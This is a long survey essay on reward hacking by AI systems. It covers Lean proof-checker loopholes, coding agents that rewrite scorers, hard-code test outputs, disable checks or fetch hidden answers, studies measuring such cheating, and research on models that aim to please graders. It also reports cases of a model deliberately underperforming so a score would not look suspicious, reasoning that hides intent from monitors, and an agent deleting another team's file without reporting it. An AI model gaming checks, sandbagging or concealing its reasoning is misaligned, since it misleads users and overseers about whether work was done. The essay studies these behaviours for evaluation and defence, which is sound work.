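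Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz file in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He wrote that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness errors in Isabelle too, and for all he knows someone will find a monstrous one tomorrow. The question in his title is about design. Isabelle's main logic has no built-in rules for inductive types. Software outside the kernel constructs them from a few simpler principles, so a mistake in that software normally makes the construction fail rather than producing a false theorem. Lean cannot easily switch to this design, but some of its developers are moving in the same direction. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, and Breitner's new tool re-expresses inductive types in simpler terms.

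Two specialists in formal verification, Max and Thomas, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it on the community's forum, and the flaw goes undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

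Max, who has a background in cybersecurity, expects laboratories to train heavily on Lean because it checks proofs automatically. He thinks reinforcement learning reliably produces models that cheat, and that they will soon cheat well enough to pass a quick expert review. He wonders whether some of the errors OpenAI reported first appeared as reward hacking in training. Nothing published supports this suspicion, and Lean's release notes attribute the three later August errors to adversarial testing.

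Thomas reviews Lean metaprograms for a living. He agrees that more kernel errors will turn up and that some model will exploit one, but he doubts that it could fool Lean experts for two days. They can load the exported proof in a clean process and inspect it in many ways, and an exploit built to get past the kernel will probably look odd in at least one of them. For example, if they write out the bad definition in the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source and compile it, they get an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Metaprograms that interfere with Lean also have to call a fairly small set of distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. He worries most about a small exploit buried in a huge file, because a model can easily produce 100 million lines.

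Thomas has the stronger argument about famous problems. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture makes every expert suspicious, and a suspicious expert with the right tools is well placed to find an error. The clause on wrong statements helps Max's side of the bet considerably, because no kernel can detect those and experts have missed them before.

Most proofs never get that kind of attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated code needs. A prover in training gets thousands of verdicts in each iteration, and no Lean programmer looks at any of them. A false proof would only have to pass the checker, so the choice of kernels matters more in training than in a public dispute. The same holds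 for cryptographic proofs. Chaliasos and Pham's *AI meets Cryptography 2* (2026) reports that an AI auditor found a critical soundness error in a supporting library.

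## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

A coding agent rarely needs a kernel error to pass its checker without doing the task, because the checker is usually a test suite that covers only some inputs, and the agent often works on the same computer as the tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, is an early public record of such cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had given programming and AI research tasks to OpenAI's o3 and other models. Some runs got impossibly high scores because the model had exploited a bug in the scoring code or found the answer the scorer used.

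METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea of cheating. Another possible explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks are harder.

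Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of this behavior. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it answered no all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

### Three kinds of shortcut

In the public cases, agents change the tests or the scoring code, write code that fits only the tests, or fetch an existing answer.

METR describes a programming-contest task in which o3 replaced the function that judges solutions with one that always reports success.

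The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found examples of the other two in its logs for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check inside the program fail. It disabled the check instead, and its patch passed the tests without fixing the bug. In another run, o3 downloaded a newer version of the library it was repairing and read how the maintainers had fixed the bug.

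One run can combine several shortcuts. METR asked o3 for a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

An agent that fetches an answer and copies it usually repairs the bug, whereas one that disables a check or rewrites the scorer leaves the user with broken code.

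### Visible tests and hidden tests

Hidden tests are the standard defence against code that passes only the visible tests. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how well this defence works by giving three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Each agent could edit the remaining tests and the script that ran them, which were in its working folder.

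To detect cheating, they checked for programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, checked for edits to the test files, and had language-model judges read the finished programs. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, blatant cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded expected answers, writing them directly into its program, on 0.7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so on 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI edited the test script on 0.7%. The other nine problems had faulty tests, and the agents hard-coded answers to them in 22% to 44% of cases. One of these problems has many correct pairs of numbers, but its test accepted only (20250126, 1). A program that solves the problem has almost no chance of producing that pair, so it is debatable whether hard-coding it is wrong.

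The detection methods often gave different results. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but only seven were cheating. Three used rules of thumb that worked on most inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another three faulty programs, all rule-of-thumb solutions by Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test because the problem's test inputs were poorly spread. In at least two other cases, Claude Code hard-coded so few answers that it failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden test results would not have revealed the attempt.

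Watching for edits did no better. It flagged six of Gemini's runs, but in five the agent had deleted the test files after its program passed, apparently to tidy up, and in the sixth the submitted program was correct anyway.

The judges did best. As a judge, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases on the clear problems and wrongly flagged one program. Across all the problems, it missed two of the twelve confirmed cases among programs submitted by Codex and Claude Code. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because people only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench.

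*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests that are harder to pass by luck. Agents had to build 30 complete programs, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the written specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a gap of zero is achievable.

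Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but the gap was often large and tended to grow with the size of the program. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though the fit explains only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote looked up each input in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

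Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search program that directed the agent kept the version with the highest visible score, so it kept the table instead of the compiler. Selecting by visible score was enough to replace a half-working program with a useless one, even though nobody was training the model at this point.

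Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code could not use columns that its joining code had produced. "Reward hacking gap" is a rather broad name for a measure that includes so much unfinished work. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests a lack of skill more than a tendency to cheat. Either way, a user who sees only the visible tests would think the code works better than it does.

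Showing agents more tests narrowed the gap on some tasks and widened it on others. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Agents do more than solve contest problems and build programs from scratch. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and recovering missing records. Every job could be done honestly. A grader that the agents could not access recomputed the correct results, and fixed rules checked the agents' logs for shortcuts.

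In one log-search task, o3 noticed a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader. It copied them in two steps, while the honest method takes about eight. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the submission checker and saw that the checker only required certain numbers and a model file, so it submitted invented numbers and an empty file.

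The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and were higher for models trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Thaman then made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, for example by enlarging the data or tightening the time limit. The rate rose for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive individually, but because every model's rate rose, a model that never cheats on easy tasks may still cheat on hard ones.

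Thaman also joined tasks into chains in which each step needed the previous step's results. Cheating rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first one whose result the agent cannot check for itself, and Thaman thinks this makes the agent more likely to take shortcuts.

The most recent public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate reached 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

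The 62.8% figure is not an estimate of how many of a model's accepted solutions are fake, because Gray Swan also counts failures other than fooling a grader. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That is a serious failure, but it has little to do with passing a test without doing the work.

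*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) asks whether the low rates at the top of the table mean the end of reward hacking. Thaman's harder tasks are a good reason to doubt it. Gabor and colleagues saw cheating decline in successive Anthropic models, but they also cautioned that a falling rate on a fixed set of problems may only mean that the cheating has moved to harder ones. Still, the large differences between current models suggest that developers have some control over the behaviour.

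Much less evidence comes from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so we can't use them to estimate how often either behaviour occurs.

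### When looking up the answer is legitimate

Programmers have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench, and many of the fixes are on the public web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents use these fixes. The study comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model. It covers 731 runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. An auditing model was given each run's transcript (the record of everything the agent wrote and did) but not whether the run had passed.

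The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted patch or the repaired file on the web. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, because its copy of the project included changes made after the bug.

Jain then removed the history and blocked network access, except for package downloads. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point.

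If 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes used a retrieved fix, those runs account for about 55 of its 87.1 points. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those bugs without looking up the fix. Some of the 14 points may have come from legitimate solutions, since blocking the network also cut the agent off from documentation.

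Whether looking up an existing fix is cheating depends on what the score is for. A user with a broken program usually wants the agent to find an existing fix. The maintainers have already reviewed and tested it, and a careful programmer would search for it before writing a new one. Like a fix memorized in training, the patch does what the tests check for, so the agent has not gamed the tests.

The score is still weaker evidence of skill, because a new bug has no existing fix to copy. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow web access, because using the context around a codebase is part of the skill they measure. Jain asks evaluators to state which conditions they used.

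Whether retrieval counts as gaming also depends on what the agent retrieves. Any user's agent can find a maintainer's patch, but hidden tests and a scorer's precomputed answers exist only because someone is running an evaluation. In Cursor's logs, one agent obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the exact error message they expected. Doing this helps no user, and it would be gaming even on a benchmark that allowed web searches.

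Some runs fall in between. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with the copy of the program installed on its machine, but the bug did not appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. This is sensible in an ordinary job, but it invalidates the measurement.

### Telling agents not to cheat

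The simplest remedy, instructing the model not to cheat, hardly worked when METR tested it in 2025. METR added various warnings to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 twenty times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

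*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a much stronger effect on newer models. The study, conducted for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program or analyse a file to find a secret string. The checker accepts the right string however the agent obtained it. Each model attempted each puzzle once without a warning, once with a polite rule against looking up the solution, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure.

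| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes involving cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Polite rule | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Listed prohibitions and a threat | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

The share of puzzles solved honestly went up, perhaps because models that would have searched for the answer had to try the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the clearest change, going from attempting to cheat on 65.2% of puzzles to none. But eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the strictest instruction. In seven runs, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Each model had only one attempt per puzzle, so a difference of four puzzles or fewer for a single model could be chance.

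The kind of cheating changed as well. From the mildest condition to the strictest, the number of runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25. The number in which the agent searched its own test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this for the first time.

The agents had web search tools, and in the first condition, which produced the 33.0%, nobody had told them not to look for solutions. Almost all the cheating in that condition was web search, so part of the fall to 18.6% probably comes from models learning that a rule existed. The 8.5% is more worrying because it counts attempts made after an explicit warning.

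Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier CAISI estimate by Hamin and Edelman, who found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. The CAISI figure leaves out failed attempts, so the closest match in the Dreadnode study is the 78 passes involving cheating out of 506 runs without a warning. That rate, 15.4%, is still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

The two studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. Kouremetis and colleagues instead conclude that earlier audits underestimated the problem. CAISI's logs came from older models, and only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by searching the web, in four runs altogether. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode supplied a search tool. Dreadnode also counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, such as a search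 that named the contest, even if the search didn't help. CAISI counted a run only if the cheating produced the solution, and it presented its figure as a lower bound.

Low averages can also hide differences between models. CAISI found grader gaming in 0.2% of its SWE-bench Verified runs, all from o4-mini, so the rate was 1% for that model and zero for the other four.

### Why the rates are not comparable

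The published rates run from zero to nearly two thirds, but each study chose its own tasks, instructions and definition of cheating.

| Source | Tasks | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software and AI research tasks | Any confirmed attempt | 0.7% on HCAST and about 30% on RE-Bench, for o3 |
| Gabor and colleagues | Clear contest problems with editable tests | Hard-coded answers or altered tests | 0.7% to 2.1% |
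| Thaman | Multi-step jobs without a network | Any shortcut found in the logs | 0% to 13.9% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Security puzzles with web search and no warning | Any attempt | 0% to 65.2% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Security puzzles from the same benchmark | Success because of cheating | At least 0.3% overall |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios | Cheating, including crossing boundaries | 0.8% to 62.8% |

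The same model can cheat at very different rates depending on the test and the instructions. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In the Dreadnode study, it tried to cheat on 56.5% of puzzles without a warning and 8.7% with the strictest warning. Citing only one of these figures could make the model seem to cheat often or rarely.

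The measured rate of reward hacking can change by a factor of ten depending on how it is defined. In *EVILGENIE*, Claude Code hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the clear problems, and on another 20.7% it submitted a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues classed the rule-of-thumb programs as undesirable but not as reward hacking, though another researcher might reasonably have counted them.

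Small changes to the prompt also affect the results. Jain notes that the model tried to find the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. Comparing models is much safer within a single study, where they all face the same conditions, but even then the ranking may depend on which scenarios the designers chose.

### What each safeguard misses

Altered tests are the easiest problem to fix. Several models in CAISI's logs edited the tests but gained nothing, because SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files before grading. Other shortcuts need different defences, and each of those has gaps.

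Hidden tests catch a table of memorized outputs, as the compiler task showed. They cannot detect a fix that the agent looked up, because a correct patch passes every test. They may also miss a rule of thumb if the hidden inputs resemble the visible ones, which is why *SpecBench* combines features instead of adding more inputs. They only work while they stay hidden, and one agent in Cursor's logs found a web page that displayed a task's hidden tests together with the official fix. They also don't help if the designers misunderstood the task, which is the coding equivalent of a wrong formal statement.

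Transcript review can detect when an agent has looked up a fix, because the transcript records the search. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rate their confidence that the agent cheated. The system combines their scores, and people then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

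Reviewers still miss cases. METR checked the same set of runs for cheating in two ways, by looking for suspiciously high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cheating runs, the language model alone found two more, and the score method alone found another. Dreadnode's judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for telltale phrases and commands, and a person settled disagreements between the judge and the program.

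An agent's explanations don't reliably reveal whether it took a shortcut. In Thaman's study, agents stated no reason for 28% of their shortcuts, so a reviewer who looked only for incriminating reasoning would have missed those. Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable, since AISI found that models less than half the time described their own attempted cheating as wrong.

Some cases are hard even for people to classify. On one of METR's tasks, agents often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit learned in training. In other runs, only someone who knew the subject could tell a clever optimization from a trick. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids such judgements by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. But this method cannot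 measure how agents use other loopholes.

Review may also come too late when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread to agents that have seen a rejected cheat.

Sealed environments prevent some shortcuts instead of detecting them afterwards. Thaman restricted which files agents could read, protected the scoring code and checked each step more strictly. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is the best evidence for any single remedy, though the cheating rates include only shortcuts that could be detected with Thaman's rules.

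Sealing the test environment stops only the leaks that someone has thought of. CAISI discovered that agents had found the secret string for one Cybench task in a configuration file. Sealing also doesn't fix weak tests, because an agent can write answers to the visible tests into its program without any network access.

Restricting internet access takes away tools that agents would have in real work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the center now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. For security tasks, it allows software downloads and a short list of websites, because agents had legitimate uses for them, such as reading documentation or looking up the factors of a large number.

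Blocking web access does not stop an agent from reproducing a fix it memorized in training, and its transcript may then contain no web search that a reviewer could catch. Using bugs from private code avoids this problem, and Cursor prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, partly because it draws on code that is not public. However, outsiders cannot rerun a private benchmark to check the scores.

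## Why optimization finds loopholes

No combination of these safeguards closes every loophole, so any checker will sometimes accept false work. How much this matters depends on how often the AI system can pass by doing the real work.

### False acceptances on hard problems

Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability p of being genuine work that the checker accepts, and probability q of being false work that it accepts. The false share of all accepted work is then q/(p + q). The table illustrates this with invented numbers, keeping q fixed at one in a thousand.

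| Chance of genuine success per attempt (p) | Share of accepted work that is false |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |

The checker is equally good in all four rows. On the easiest problem it accepts 400 sound proofs for every false one, and on the hardest it accepts 10 false proofs for every sound one. False proofs therefore make up a larger share of accepted proofs on hard problems, where a success also attracts the most attention.

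Making more attempts doesn't improve the ratio of sound to false proofs among those accepted. Someone who samples 1,000 attempts at the hardest problem has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted proof, but an accepted proof is still ten times as likely to be false as sound.

Even a much better checker can wrongly accept an attempt during a large training run. If q, the probability of a false acceptance per attempt, is one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 8,192 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^8192, or about 0.56. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made that many attempts in a single iteration.

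In practice, q also varies from problem to problem. DeepSeek's small model had false successes on PutnamBench and none on the easier miniF2F, as the arithmetic suggests, but it also had none in graduate-level physics. Thaman's agents, by contrast, took more shortcuts as their tasks got harder. If q rises while p falls, the false share grows even faster than in the table.

### What training adds

Training changes what the model tries next, while selection only filters its attempts. Genuine and false proofs get the same reward if the checker accepts them. On the hardest problem in the table, there are about ten times as many accepted false proofs as genuine ones, so the false proofs would receive about ten times as much reinforcement in total.

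A loophole may also be easier to reuse than a genuine proof. A proof of one theorem might help only slightly with the next, but a way to suppress Lean's warnings could work on thousands. But a prover can also learn genuine skills that carry over to many new problems, such as when to use induction. If it learns them quickly enough, p may rise faster than q, so the arithmetic doesn't settle which kind of success will become more common.

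Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact expression for how a habit spreads. Let s be 1 if an output uses the loophole and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average of s, meaning the share of outputs that use it. Let ω be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the change in T is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

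For example, suppose 1% of outputs use a loophole and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The average of ω × s is then 0.015. The average of ω is always 1 and the average of s is 0.01, so subtracting their product leaves 0.005. The loophole's share therefore rises by 0.005, from 1% to 1.5%.

The equation doesn't include the reason an output earned its reward, so a habit can spread either because it causes success or because it tends to accompany success. A habit that the model never produces can't spread this way, because s is then always 0 and so is the covariance. A loophole that a model uses once in a million attempts can persist for a long time without earning any reward.

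Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reasoning about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. The intuition is that working out what the grader checks helps in every environment, while a trick for one test suite doesn't carry over to the next. This would be a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard way to teach general skills.

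### How strong the evidence is

Developers rarely publish their training runs, so researchers mostly compare models before and after reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models this way. In each pair, the developer produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning.

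The researchers tested the models in eight settings. In one, a sales agent that was short of its quota could meet it by logging invalid sales. In another, one of the tests for a coding problem expected a wrong answer, so a program could pass every test only by giving that answer.

The second model exploited its task more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. This is consistent with reinforcement learning causing the increase, because all the models had trained on coding problems.

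The comparison gives less evidence about how training had this effect. Some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat, so part of the increase is added skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the training data of the leading commercial models they tested, so they couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from loopholes that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

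EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is the best evidence that models rewarded for passing weak checkers don't inevitably learn to cheat. The nonprofit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each loophole had its own weak checker, and a secure checker showed which programs worked. The researchers rewarded Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for passing the weak checkers, tried many variations of the training, and expected the models to learn to cheat.

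The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstated the cheating, because some of it came from honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for loopholes, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. So two models can be equally able to find loopholes but use them at very different rates.

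These results fit the Price equation, since selection has very little effect on a loophole that a model almost never tries. By contrast, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute gave the models the idea. In the prompt, they described three ways to defeat the tests and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most training configurations.

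The Qwen result is only slightly reassuring, because EleutherAI had the resources only for small models and limited training. But it is evidence against the claim that a prover trained by reinforcement learning will find "any" loophole. Whether the prover finds one depends heavily on how often it tries the loophole at the start of training, which a developer can influence.

### Learning to please the grader

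More worryingly, a model may learn to aim at getting its output accepted rather than at doing the task. This is hard to detect because both goals lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what it believes those preferences are. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy follows the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is favoring the grader's preferences over users'.

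The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more. Their preferences between users, developers and the law changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to the documents.

In another test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

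Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, possibly because they made honesty more prominent in general. This makes the individual rates hard to interpret, though the growing gap is striking. The o3 versions also differed from the model OpenAI released.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The failure doesn't refute the original finding, because Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, but one training run at one company is weak evidence for a general claim about reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which analyses a broader family of score-driven motivations, also says it is far from certain that they will arise.

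### Do models know that they are cheating?

The selection argument holds even if a model doesn't know that its proof is empty. The Graph2Tac solver, which used a false axiom to "prove" 38% of one package's theorems, had no way to think about graders. The same could be true of DeepSeek's small prover. Its use of cardinal numbers helped it get past the harness, but that doesn't show that it understood why.

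Some models clearly do represent the difference between satisfying a grader and doing what the user wants. In METR's example, o3 represented its plan as contrary to the user's wishes. Højmark and colleagues print a case in which the user asks for an odd number, attached data shows a grader that rewards even ones, and a version of o3 explicitly chooses to satisfy the grader. They also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

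A habit that a model learned unknowingly will probably stop working when the developer fixes the loophole, but a model that reasons about its grader can look for another loophole and may also hide what it does.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its awareness of the grader. On tests designed to reveal whether a model tries to please its grader, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

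A model's reasoning can differ from its actions without deliberate concealment. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model's written reasoning was an honest attempt at the problem, but its final program cheated anyway. This happened more in runs with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, though they compared too few runs to be sure of the cause. When someone deleted all the reasoning from one of their released models, it still cheated in 20 out of 20 samples. At least in that model, the reasoning seems to have no longer affected the outcome.

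Training a model against incriminating reasoning can make the model's reasoning even less informative. Vaid summarizes a 2025 OpenAI experiment (Baker and colleagues) in which a monitor detected a model's reward hacking by reading its reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's judgement to the reward and trained hard on it, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intent.

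If a cheat with candid reasoning earns less reward than the same cheat with innocent-looking reasoning, training favours the innocent-looking version. This selection effect explains why a model's reasoning can look innocent when it cheats, without assuming that the model wanted to hide anything.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) suggested that cheating learned on coding problems can spread to other behaviour, which makes it harder for a developer to tolerate. The researchers gave a model knowledge of some reward hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments where the hacks worked. Models that learned to cheat there also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call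 this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model on the wider misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and their own training code. The cheating reappeared fairly reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the runs that learned from documents alone, the most affected used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It misbehaved in 65% of cases on a test called Frame Colleague, but in between 2.5% and 5.5% of cases on the three other tests.

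They also ran the same training with the hacks disabled. This comparison matters because the 7-billion-parameter model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even then. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more with the hacks enabled than with them disabled. Two of the four models got worse after training only on documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen.

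Learning to cheat seems to lead to wider misbehaviour in some models, but not reliably. Golechha and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Their environments had only three hacks, which a model can memorize without learning anything broader. Open models may also associate reward hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, so cheating would change how they see themselves less.

The second idea underlies a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that using it isn't disobedience. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial fix that can still lead to unwanted behaviour. It showed no clear benefit in a small test by Golechha and colleagues.

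Good behaviour can generalize in the same way when reinforcement learning rewards it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, and reported improvements on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A loophole can also spread without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, and a correct program always failed it, so p, as defined above, was zero and every accepted program was a cheat. An honest agent could still submit the correct program or report the fault.

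When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid found that most of the gap came from a sentence telling teams that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams did. The sentence described the checker accurately, but many agents apparently took it as permission to cheat.

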